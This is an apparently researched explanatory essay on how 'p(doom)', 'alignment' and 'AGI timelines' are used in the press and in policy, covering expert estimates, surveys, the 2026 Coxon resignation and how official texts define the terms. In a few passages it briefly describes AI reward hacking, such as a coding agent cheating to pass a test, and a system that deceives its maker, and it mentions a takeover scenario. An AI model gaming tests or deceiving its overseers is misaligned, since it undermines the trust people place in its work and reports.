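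Assumptions about how people will respond are the hardest to spot. The founder of the speech-synthesis website 15.ai gives a figure below 1% because, in the founder's view, humanity will always find ways to intervene. Someone who thinks unrestrained AI would very probably kill everyone, but is confident that governments will restrain it, could give the same answer. A low p(doom) can therefore reflect either trust in regulation or a belief that regulation is unnecessary. A commenter under another LessWrong post, *Taboo P(doom)*, noted that the term can also mean either the chance that a disaster will happen or the chance that one is already inevitable, and only the first meaning leaves room for preventing it.

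The scope of well-known estimates varies accordingly:

| Person | Figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, former chief AI scientist at Meta | below 0.01% | Less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity |
| Lex Fridman, podcaster | 10% | AI kills everyone at any time, by King's account |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | Human extinction within ten years of 2026 |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
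| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 5% to 50% | Humans doom themselves and AI helps cause it |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Britain's AI Safety Institute | 50% | Doom, if someone creates superintelligence |

Bengio is one of the few people who explained part of how they reached their estimate, which in his case was 20%. In 2023 he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn it against humanity at scale. The product of these two probabilities is more than 25%, so he must have also allowed for something else.

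### Christiano's and Hinton's different answers

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who was then running the Alignment Research Center, published a post called "My views on 'doom'". He wrote that people often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, but that the answer depended on the version of the question. He therefore gave separate estimates: about a 20% chance of AI taking over, about 20% for the death of most or all humans, and about 50% for humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI. These outcomes overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

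On 3 May *The Independent* ran the headline "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". The number was accurate, but it was Christiano's estimate for the broadest outcome, which includes futures in which people are still alive. A reader who took "doom" to mean extinction would have got a figure two and a half times his estimate for that outcome. He had written his post to keep several questions separate, but the headline gave only the largest number. Christiano had also left OpenAI before it released ChatGPT.

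Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun and later won a Nobel Prize, has given two figures for roughly the same question. In 2024 he said he personally thought the existential threat was "more than 50 percent", a remark collected in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When he takes into account the views of other experts who are much less worried, he says 10% to 20%. Forecasters call the first kind of figure an "inside view" or independent impression, and the second an all-things-considered estimate.

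Most people should probably act on an all-things-considered estimate, since it uses more information. But such estimates are poorly suited to averaging across experts. If Hinton has already moved his number towards his colleagues', a journalist who averages his number with theirs counts the colleagues twice. News reports nearly always give 10% to 20% for Hinton without mentioning his other figure. He does not claim much confidence in either figure. In the Axios explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) quotes Hinton telling CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

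### What surveys of researchers found

A survey doesn't rely on the estimates of a few famous people. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers for the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. The survey had 2,778 participants. The mean answer was 14.4% and the median 5%.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. A few very high answers barely affect it, but they pull up the mean. If five people answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 54%, for example, the median would be 5% and the mean 14.4%. The gap in the real survey likewise shows that most respondents gave low figures and a minority gave very high ones. Neither number alone describes what "AI researchers think". IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reported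 an "average estimate of 5%" for extinction. Most readers take "average" to mean the mean, which was nearly three times as high, and the survey question had covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

Critics objected to the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* interviewed Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take part, and he declined after reading the questions, many of which he thought took the "AI-doomer" perspective. Some asked respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine better than people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Only about 14% of those invited took part, and if people who worry about AI were more willing to answer, the results would be too high. Dietterich's refusal illustrates how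 that could happen, though one refusal cannot show how large the effect was. In another survey, mentioned by Fast Company, AI engineers gave an average p(doom) of 40%. The two averages are hardly comparable, because each depends so much on who answers and what they take "doom" to mean.

The University of Queensland (2026) and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a later survey in June 2026. It asked 272 experts how likely various AI risks were to cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if current practices continued. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems ranked highest, at 21.5%, followed by cyberattacks and weapons at 21%. False information ranked lowest, at 12.8%.

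These questions are more precise than a bare p(doom) because they specify a period and an assumption about what people will do. But they concern catastrophic harm, which humanity could survive, so the answers do not show that experts have become more worried about extinction since 2023. Scribner printed a chart of the answers directly under the heading "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?", where a reader could easily mistake 21.5% for the chance of everyone dying.

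### The case for dropping the term

Some of the strongest criticism of p(doom) comes from people who share the fear behind it. In a January 2024 post, King asked people who want to reduce the risk to stop using the term. He labelled the post "complete speculation" based on many arguments on Twitter. He thought the term was ambiguous and also bad for persuasion, because most people are not used to explicit probabilities, and an odd way of talking attached to an odd claim makes both easier to dismiss. Campaigners convinced the public of the dangers of nuclear war and climate change without centring their argument on probability. King advised using ordinary language about AI, such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology," and getting people used to numbers on uncontroversial subjects first, such as a 60% chance of going to a party.

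King also called p(doom) a "shibboleth", a password by which members of a group recognise each other. At parties in the San Francisco Bay Area, people were opening conversations by asking each other's p(doom). King wrote that some gave a high number to show they belonged, which made it harder to discuss the real probability honestly. This also let opponents treat everyone with a high number as one group and dismiss them all when one made a bad argument.

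Replies to the post were divided. One reader, quetzal_rainbow, doubted that plain language would help. The reader argued that an opponent who is told AI is risky will answer that all technologies are risky and we are still alive, and that the only way forward is then to discuss how probable the harm is. The reader also thought that people stand out far more for believing AI may well kill everyone than for using any abbreviation. King replied that people respond more to familiar phrases than to ideas, and will often accept an idea in new words after rejecting it in the old ones.

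Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, described two people who both expect AI to take power from humanity without killing it. One counts this as doom and reports 90%. The other counts only extinction and reports 5%, adding that AI is worth the risk. The first then wrongly concludes that the second thinks loss of control is unlikely, when they both expect it and disagree about whether it matters. Christiano, also replying, wanted to go further than King. He thought the technical term "existential risk" tends to confuse wider audiences too, and that speakers should name the outcome they mean, such as extinction or AI takeover.

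One reader argued that such a guess could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and so excludes nothing. King answered that the factor should apply to odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Dividing those odds by ten gives 1 to 90, or about 1%, and multiplying them by ten gives 10 to 9, or about 53%. The reader still found this uninformative. The range is wide, but it excludes both LeCun's figure and the 99.99% that Scribner reports for Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher. A government that accepted even the 1% figure would have a serious problem.

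The Cosmos Institute makes the more basic objection that nobody can check a p(doom) against records. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six, and anyone with the same records could check his sum. The lack of such a check is a good reason not to present a p(doom) as a measurement, but it does not make the underlying judgment worthless, since people also have to decide about wars and new technologies without a table of past cases. Still, nobody has a record of predicting human extinction like the one an election forecaster builds up over many contests.

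Defenders of the term claim less for it than its critics suppose. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters*, a LessWrong post, admits that the usual explanation of a probability, as the odds at which someone would bet, does not work for the apocalypse. It argues that a careful definition can still make the number more than "an astrological sign". *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking people who build advanced AI for their figure to decide how to talk to them. It argues that anyone who answers below 1% probably does not know the arguments, while someone who answers 80% needs to discuss what to do about the risk. The post grants that the number is of little use when both people already know the subject. This defence still supports King's description of the term as a shibboleth, because the answer serves mainly to classify the person giving it.

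### Coxon's resignation

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there for four months, and at OpenAI before that, and he gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. He accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

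People had resigned over safety before, but this time colleagues still at the company publicly agreed. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan for controlling a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years, and a third, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The deadlines differ, since "by the end of the decade" means about four years and "within a decade" means ten.

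Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported more than 110 million views of Coxon's post by the following day. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with earlier warnings. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which similarly complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. Lichtenberg also refers to over 100 million accounts, but fewer people probably saw Coxon's post, because one account can produce many views.

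Lichtenberg's main explanation is timing. By September most Americans opposed new data centres near their homes and worried about electricity prices, so a warning about AI companies reached an audience that already distrusted them. That opposition barely existed in 2023 and 2024. The explanation fits the dates, but it does not separate the effect of the public mood from the effects of other changes, including the colleagues' agreement and a year of rapid progress in AI. Lichtenberg also suggests a possible availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it.

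Coxon's wording may also have helped. He used almost the same sentence that King had recommended in 2024, without an abbreviation or calculation. There is no sign that he took it from King, and one post is not enough to test King's advice. But the claim reached its largest audience in plain English, and journalists then used the term p(doom) to explain it.

Axios did this in two articles on 9 September. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described probability talk as a dialect of the AI labs, in which a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside the labs hear a safety alarm, as they would if Boeing's head of safety announced before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is imperfect because an aircraft's risk can be estimated from tests and past flights.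 But a passenger who learned that the 10% was only an informed guess would hardly be reassured, and Hubinger's phrase "earnestly believe" suggests that he meant his statement seriously.

Scribner's explainer defined p(doom) as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario. Scribner warned that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society, and that no scientific method can determine the odds. This is more careful than much of the coverage in 2023. Yet Scribner went on to ask "What are the odds of p(doom)?" and wrote of p(doom) becoming more likely once AGI arrives, using the term for the catastrophe itself rather than its probability. NPR had used it the same way in 2023, when it described one expert's p(doom) as AI taking over a power grid.

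Many people thought Hubinger's post was either a public-relations blunder or a deliberate attempt to make Anthropic's technology look powerful weeks before the company was due to go public. The second suspicion resembles Tyler's in 2009, that people predict doom because they profit from it. It doesn't fit Coxon well, because he gave up his shares. Axios noted that influential people in AI, including Hinton and Amodei, had been giving similar or higher figures for years, so Hubinger had not invented an alarming number for the occasion.

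Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the same week. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". He gave no percentage this time, but he specified the condition and the outcome, as he had recommended under King's post.

### How members of Congress responded

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, wanted a special session on AI. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, called the risk "scary as hell", as Lichtenberg reports. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, promoted a bipartisan bill that would require developers to build in a "kill switch" for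 people to operate. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI.

Others were more cautious. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican and the co-sponsor of Lieu's bill, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats spoke of AI as a task for 2027, if they won a majority.

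Solender quotes no member of Congress who used the term "p(doom)" or gave a figure. They had heard the claim, made by people who build AI, that it could kill everyone, and several treated that as a reason to legislate without saying how likely they thought it was. Lieu's bill predated the episode, so Coxon's post cannot have inspired it, though it did give the bill publicity.

The claim did not persuade everyone who wanted action. A senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who bring extreme predictions to Congress usually damage their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI because it would save their own staff from having to learn the subject.

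## What "alignment" came to mean in the press and in policy

An AI system has to be aligned with something, so anyone who calls a system "aligned" should be able to say what it is aligned with. Researchers have given several answers, including human values, the interests of humanity and the wishes of the system's operator, but newspapers and governments often use the word without giving one.

### The technical senses

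In November 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, wrote about the "value alignment problem". A typical AI system looks for the actions that score highest on a goal its designers wrote down. If the designers left out something people care about, the system may sacrifice it completely to raise its score. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. In a later essay for Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, he suggested that machines could learn what people value by watching them. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee in the morning would learn that the owner likes coffee, without coming to want any. Russell expected household robots and self-driving cars to need this ability, so the problem applied to them as well as to superintelligence.

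Nobody has established who first used the word this way. In *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls that Russell suggested it to MIRI in 2014. Another participant in the discussion asked Russell about this at an event, and he said he had not coined the name. MIRI's drafts switched from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" between 23 October and 20 November 2014. MIRI wanted a more neutral word than "friendly", and it left out Russell's "value" so that people would not think teaching a machine values was the whole problem.

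Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, reserved the word for systems smarter than people. They called such a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Its designers would have to specify good goals, make the system pursue them, and ensure that it lets people correct mistakes. They argued that testing alone would not give enough confidence, because a capable search can find solutions nobody expected. In one experiment, a program meant to evolve an oscillator instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers, a solution that a simulation of the circuit would never have revealed.

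Yudkowsky adopted the word in 2015 and broadened its meaning. Arbital's *AI alignment* page uses it for all research on how to build advanced AI that "produces good outcomes in the real world", and compares alignment to pointing a rocket in the right direction. The page rejects "control problem" because that sounds like wrestling with a rocket that is already off course. It rejects "AI safety" because that makes safety sound like an optional extra, whereas engineers have no separate theory of bridges that don't fall down. But by July 2016, in a research agenda on machine learning, MIRI was using "aligned" as shorthand for "aligned with the interests of the operators", which can be very different from humanity's interests.

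Paul Christiano narrowed the term in April 2018, defining an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018) found no single accepted definition that December, but noted that this one was gaining ground. Christiano's definition concerns the machine's motives, not its competence. If an AI buys apples because it wrongly believes its owner prefers them to oranges, it has made a mistake but is still aligned. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, Christiano called this "intent alignment". The definition excludes the question of what people ought to want. It also excludes precautions such as locking a machine in a secure box, which MIRI's broader sense included. One early reader objected that if Christiano called alignment the most urgent problem, listeners could easily think he meant the broader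 sense.

The name still spread quickly. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a forum post, traces it from a newsletter in April 2018 to the research site Alignment Forum that July, then to Wikipedia in April 2020 and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* that October. In November 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind gave the laboratories a more practical version of the idea in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which asked how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions".

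In January 2022, alignment became a selling point for a product. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that followed users' instructions better. Paid labelers wrote examples of good answers and ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, then trained the language model to give answers the second model scored highly. The labelers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

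OpenAI acknowledged that these preferences came from the labelers, who worked under written guidance from its researchers, with some influence from its customers. It warned that the result might not match the preferences of any broader group. It also warned that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse, so the research programme that taught models to obey users also had to teach them to refuse some instructions.

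### Five public meanings

Public uses of the word are less consistent. On 21 April 2015, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* reported that Russell wanted intelligent machines to "remain aligned with human values". The phrase suggests a set of values that people already share.

Others use "alignment" to mean preventing an AI takeover. In December 2022 Quanta Magazine reported that alignment researchers believed machines' "inability to discern what we really want them to do is an existential risk". On 30 July 2025 Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, said that "misaligned, highly capable systems could act in ways beyond our ability to control".

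In its announcement of 27 January 2022, OpenAI used "alignment" to mean obeying the user. It wrote that its older models "aren't aligned with their users" because they had learned to predict internet text, not to perform the task a user wants. Later in the announcement, alignment also seems to include avoiding offensive output, since OpenAI wrote that the new models were "far from fully aligned or fully safe; they still generate toxic or biased outputs".

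The last meaning is political or national conformity. In July 2025 the news site AfroTech reported that US government agencies could use only language models "aligned with 'Unbiased AI Principles'", President Trump's requirements for truthfulness and political neutrality.

These meanings can conflict in a single conversation. Suppose an American asks a chatbot to write a rude leaflet about a candidate for Congress. The leaflet would be lawful, but the chatbot refuses because the company that makes it forbids campaign material about real people.

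| Sense of "aligned" | Is the chatbot aligned? |
|---|---|
| Russell's value alignment | Unclear, because the user and the candidate have opposite preferences |
| MIRI's definition of 2014 | Only if it is smarter than people and the company's policy serves a beneficial goal |
| Christiano's intent alignment | Yes with the company, no with the user |
| OpenAI's training on human rankings | Yes, if the labelers preferred refusals in such cases |
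| Preventing takeover | Apparently, since it keeps to its maker's rules |
| Obeying the user | No |
| Sharing "human values" | Yes for people who dislike personal attacks, no for people who put free speech first |
| Avoiding offensive output | Yes |
| Political conformity, under the US principles | Probably, if the company treats all parties alike |

A reporter who calls this chatbot "well aligned" might mean that it obeys the company, while a reader takes the phrase to mean that it serves the company's customers. The chatbot's refusal is also weak evidence about whether it would try to take over, because a system that planned to deceive its maker would have good reason to follow a minor rule about leaflets.

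### Official texts, with and without the word

Britain put "alignment" in the name of a government fund. On 30 July 2025 the AI Security Institute, which had dropped "safety" from its own name five months earlier, launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, researchers could get grants of up to £1 million and share up to £5 million in cloud computing from Amazon, and private investors would back companies working on alignment.

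The press release describes alignment as making AI "behave as designed" and ensuring that technology always acts "in our interests". Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wanted systems to do what "we want them to" so that they always act in "our best interests". Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences, one of the funders, spoke of "human values". These aims can conflict. An AI system that keeps gamblers betting may behave as its designers intended, and the gamblers may want to carry on, but it does not act in their interests. Nobody quoted in the release explains whom "we" refers to when people disagree.

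Someone who saw only the press release would have learned little more than that AI should behave well, but researchers who applied could tell what the UK AI Security Institute wanted to fund. The institute's *Our priority research areas* covers how to design AI systems that do not attempt actions that endanger "our collective security", and how to stop systems that do attempt them. On Christiano's definition, only the design question is about alignment. Researchers usually call the second problem AI control, although MIRI's broader sense of alignment covers both.

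The US executive order of 23 July 2025 deals much more with values than the British project does, but it never uses the word "alignment". Published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), it tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as "an existential threat to reliable AI", using "existential" in the everyday sense rather than Bostrom's. Developers must build their models "in accordance with" the order's principles, which AfroTech paraphrased as "aligned with".

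The order addresses whose judgments a model expresses. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A company can meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. This would give users some way to know what a model was aligned with. But the order itself classifies certain ideas, such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, as ideological, which many people would dispute.

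The White House published its AI Action Plan on the same day. *Seven key features of Trump's AI plan*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes investment in "interpretability, control, and robustness" as central to the plan. Interpretability is the study of how models work internally, and robustness is their ability to work reliably in unfamiliar conditions or under attack. Many alignment researchers work on these subjects. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called the British fund "yet another endorsement" of the alignment problem, a week after the White House asked for similar funding.

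The Action Plan uses the word "alignment" quite differently, telling officials to test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Alignment is undesirable in this passage, which also specifies what a model would be aligned with.

China's rules require political conformity without using the word "alignment". Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, providers and users of these services must uphold "core socialist values". An earlier draft required the output itself to reflect those values. A Chinese chatbot that refused to mock a national leader would be doing what the rules require, but the American officials testing it would count the refusal as evidence of censorship.

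The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses "alignment" in two senses. A recital, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of powerful models. An annex requires developers of the most powerful models to describe, where applicable, their "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". In the annex, alignment is a stage of training, like the work OpenAI did on InstructGPT. A company could complete and properly document this stage and still have a model that poses the risk described in the recital.

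### Misaligned with what?

"Misaligned" often appears with even less explanation. In the AXRP interview, Christiano defined a misaligned system as one that is not trying to do what we want it to do. His example was a machine like the paperclip maximizer, which works against humanity. The British institute called for research on "misaligned AI systems" and Irving warned about such systems, but neither said what the systems were misaligned with. In both cases, the word means something close to "dangerous and hard to control".

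Coverage of the project in 2026 explained alignment similarly. In February, Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) described the aim as AI that acts "safely, predictably, and under human control". In March, Griffin's *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (2026) referred to making AI systems "safer and more predictable". These short explanations are reasonable for a general reader, but they describe how an aligned system behaves and leave out whose wishes it follows. "Human control" could mean control by a user, a company or a government.

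The omission matters most when a model misbehaves. Quanta Magazine describes a programmer who wanted a robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. The programmer rewarded it for speed and penalized it whenever its front bumper hit something, so it learned to drive backwards. The robot was aligned with its reward but not with the programmer's wishes. Similarly, a coding agent that cheats to pass a test is misaligned with a user who wanted working software, though it may be doing what its training rewarded.

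The chatbot that refused to write the leaflet is also misaligned with its user, but in this case because its maker decided it should refuse. A reporter who called both systems "misaligned" without explaining the difference would be using one word for an engineering failure and a company policy. Readers could not tell whether to ask the company for better training or a different rule.

### Whose values, and what the broad word brought in

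Russell responded early to the complaint about hidden values. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he answers critics who asked what gave scientists like him the right to decide how a machine encodes human values, and he attributes the confusion to a technical term. In economics and AI research, "value" means how desirable something is to someone, whether it is a pizza or paradise, and he now thinks "preferences" is the better word. The change removes the suggestion that Russell wants to impose a moral code, but it does not settle what a machine should do when preferences conflict, as those of the candidate and the leaflet writer do. Russell had conceded in his essay for Edge that human values show "regional variations".

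OpenAI faced the same difficulty when it trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, which the company said biased the model towards the values of English-speaking people. It added that following the average labeler's preference can be wrong when a text affects a minority group, and that the group's own preferences should then be given more weight.

People inside the AI-risk community have complained too. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates "aimability" from "goalcraft". Aimability means getting a system to do what its developer, owner or user intends, whether or not that is good. Goalcraft means choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. According to the post, almost all technical work on alignment is about aimability, but people have begun to conflate the two. The difference matters because a perfectly aimable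 system would serve a dictator as well as anyone else. An announcement of progress on "alignment" may therefore sound like progress towards a good future when researchers have only made machines more obedient. LaCroix and colleagues' term "glosslighting" fits this case.

Some of the vagueness comes from ordinary English. In *Alignment*, a July 2025 Language Log post, a linguist counted research publications that contain the word in any sense. The number rose from 19,000 for 1970–1974 to 1.22 million for 2010–2014, before "AI alignment" was in common use, then fell to 967,000 for 2020–2024. The count covers every field, so it reveals little about AI, but it shows that the word was already popular. A reader who works in technology recalled raising a concern with a manager, who answered, "I am totally aligned with you". Someone used to hearing the word used this way may assume an "aligned" AI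 is generally on our side.

The Language Log post responded to a call for papers for a special track on alignment at AAAI, a large AI conference. The track's topics included human preferences, defence against malicious users, government policy, superintelligence and public participation. Another reader objected that the people who deploy AI systems need aligning, not the systems. This is a fair criticism of much writing on the subject, since a model that perfectly follows a company's wishes can still do harm if those wishes are harmful.

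Those who defend "alignment" as a broad term can point to the people and money it has attracted. In 2014, one forum reader suggested that talk of "goal alignment" would appeal to industry. The reader argued that a company whose trading software rewrites itself would want proof that the software would keep trying to make a profit, even if the company had no interest in the fate of humanity. In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave Russell more than $5.5 million for a new research centre to study value alignment, according to the Future of Life Institute.

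The British fund started at £15 million and has since awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page. OpenAI and Microsoft have joined the funders. Griffin counts more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, with successful projects in mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computing. The field Krueger described was very different, since its members wrote mainly for people they already worked with.

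*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the name of a field matters because the field's boundaries influence who works together, who gets funding and whom politicians treat as an expert. The paper is about "AI safety", but the argument also applies to "alignment". An economist is more likely to apply to a fund for "alignment" if the word seems to include economics. A broad name also lets a company present work on making chatbots polite as a contribution to the problem that worried MIRI.

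This does not prove that the word "alignment" brought in the money. Open Philanthropy was already worried about advanced AI when it funded Russell's centre, and grants of up to £1 million would attract applicants under almost any name. The AI Action Plan proposed much of the same research under the headings of interpretability, control and robustness, so governments can evidently support the work without calling it alignment. British funding may not continue at the same rate, since the UK AI Security Institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

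Even if the broad name "alignment" helped, funders could keep it for their programmes and still say what a particular model is aligned with. For example, OpenAI told customers in 2022 that InstructGPT reflected its labelers' preferences.

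## How "AGI" and "timelines" became official planning terms

Since 2024, a congressional commission's advice, a US defence law and a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI have referred to AGI, timelines for its arrival, or both, often without clearly defining AGI.

### From a nanotechnology paper to a company charter

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a November 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland. Gubrud used the term for systems that rival the human brain, reason with general knowledge and could replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Few people adopted the term.

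A few years later, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he didn't love the phrase but thought it was better than the other suggestions. He dates the book to 2005, though the publisher dates it to 2007. He learned of Gubrud's paper only later. Goertzel and Gubrud worked near each other in Maryland but did not meet until a 2010 conference on AGI.

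The word "general" separates such a machine from "narrow" AI, such as a program that only plays chess, but it doesn't specify how many things the machine must do or how well. METR's notes on definitions of AGI move directly from Gubrud's paper to OpenAI's charter of April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter compares machines with workers, whereas Gubrud had compared them with brains. Since much paid work is physical, a program that could only write and calculate might never meet this definition.

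Later attempts replaced the single threshold with a measurement. *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, grades systems by how well they perform and on how wide a range of tasks. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and many others proposed a score. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* describes it as a way to standardize the term and measure how far current AI falls short. The signatories included Jaan Tallinn, who funds AI-safety work, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of current methods.

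### What a timeline is

In forum usage, a timeline is a set of probabilities spread over dates. In 2021 the forecaster Eli Lifland roughly agreed with one published by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, which put the chance of "transformative" AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100, with the remaining third for later or never. Members of the community used these forecasts to plan their own lives. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in February 2024 that he expected to need some money within three years, because he put the chance of AGI by about then at 50%.

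Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2033 and 75% by the end of 2045. The forecast divides time into four periods of very different lengths:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 25% | 8.3% |
| 2030–2033 | 25% | 6.3% |
| 2034–2045 | 25% | 2.1% |
| After 2045, or never | 25% | |

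Three newspapers could each take a headline from it:

- "Human-level AI will arrive in 2033, expert predicts"
- "One-in-four chance of human-level AI within three years"
- "Human-level AI may be two decades away, expert admits"

The first headline uses the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Reporters usually want this number, but it makes the worst headline of the three because the forecaster sees only about a 6% chance that AGI will arrive in 2033 itself. The other two headlines are accurate, but each describes one end of the forecast.

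A planner can learn very little from a median alone. Two forecasters might both give 2033 as their median date for AGI but disagree about the years around it. One might put the chance at 5% by 2029 and 95% by 2037, while the other sees a higher chance by 2029 and a one-in-four chance that AGI won't arrive before 2046. A defence ministry that believed the second forecaster would want an emergency plan by 2029, but if it believed the first, it could probably wait a few years. A pension fund would care more about the chance of a late arrival.

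The median also differs from the mode, which is the most likely year. If the chances are even within each period, every year from 2027 to 2029 is more likely than 2033, the median. A reporter who printed the mode one year and the median the next would report a delay of at least four years, even though the forecast had not changed.

A median can mislead even when it is compared only with earlier medians. Suppose 2027 passes without AGI, and the forecaster learns nothing else. The 8.3% assigned to that year is gone, which leaves 91.7% for later dates. The new median is the point where half of that, about 45.8%, has accumulated after 2027, which in the original forecast happens at the end of 2035. The median has moved two years later in one year, but the forecaster already expected this shift if 2027 passed without AGI or other news.

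Some forecasts reach governments with a date but no probability. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", its term for something close to AGI, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* could not establish how likely the company thought this was. "We expect" suggests a probability above 50%, but other statements by the company and its head, Dario Amodei, were weaker.

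### *AI 2027* and the reports of its delay

The best-known timeline is *AI 2027*, a story by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes month by month how a company might automate its own research and produce a superintelligence. It has two endings: a "race" ending in which the AI wipes out humanity around 2030, and a "slowdown" ending in which people keep control. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered the scenario as a prediction, with footnotes and supporting forecasts, and said they were not recommending either course.

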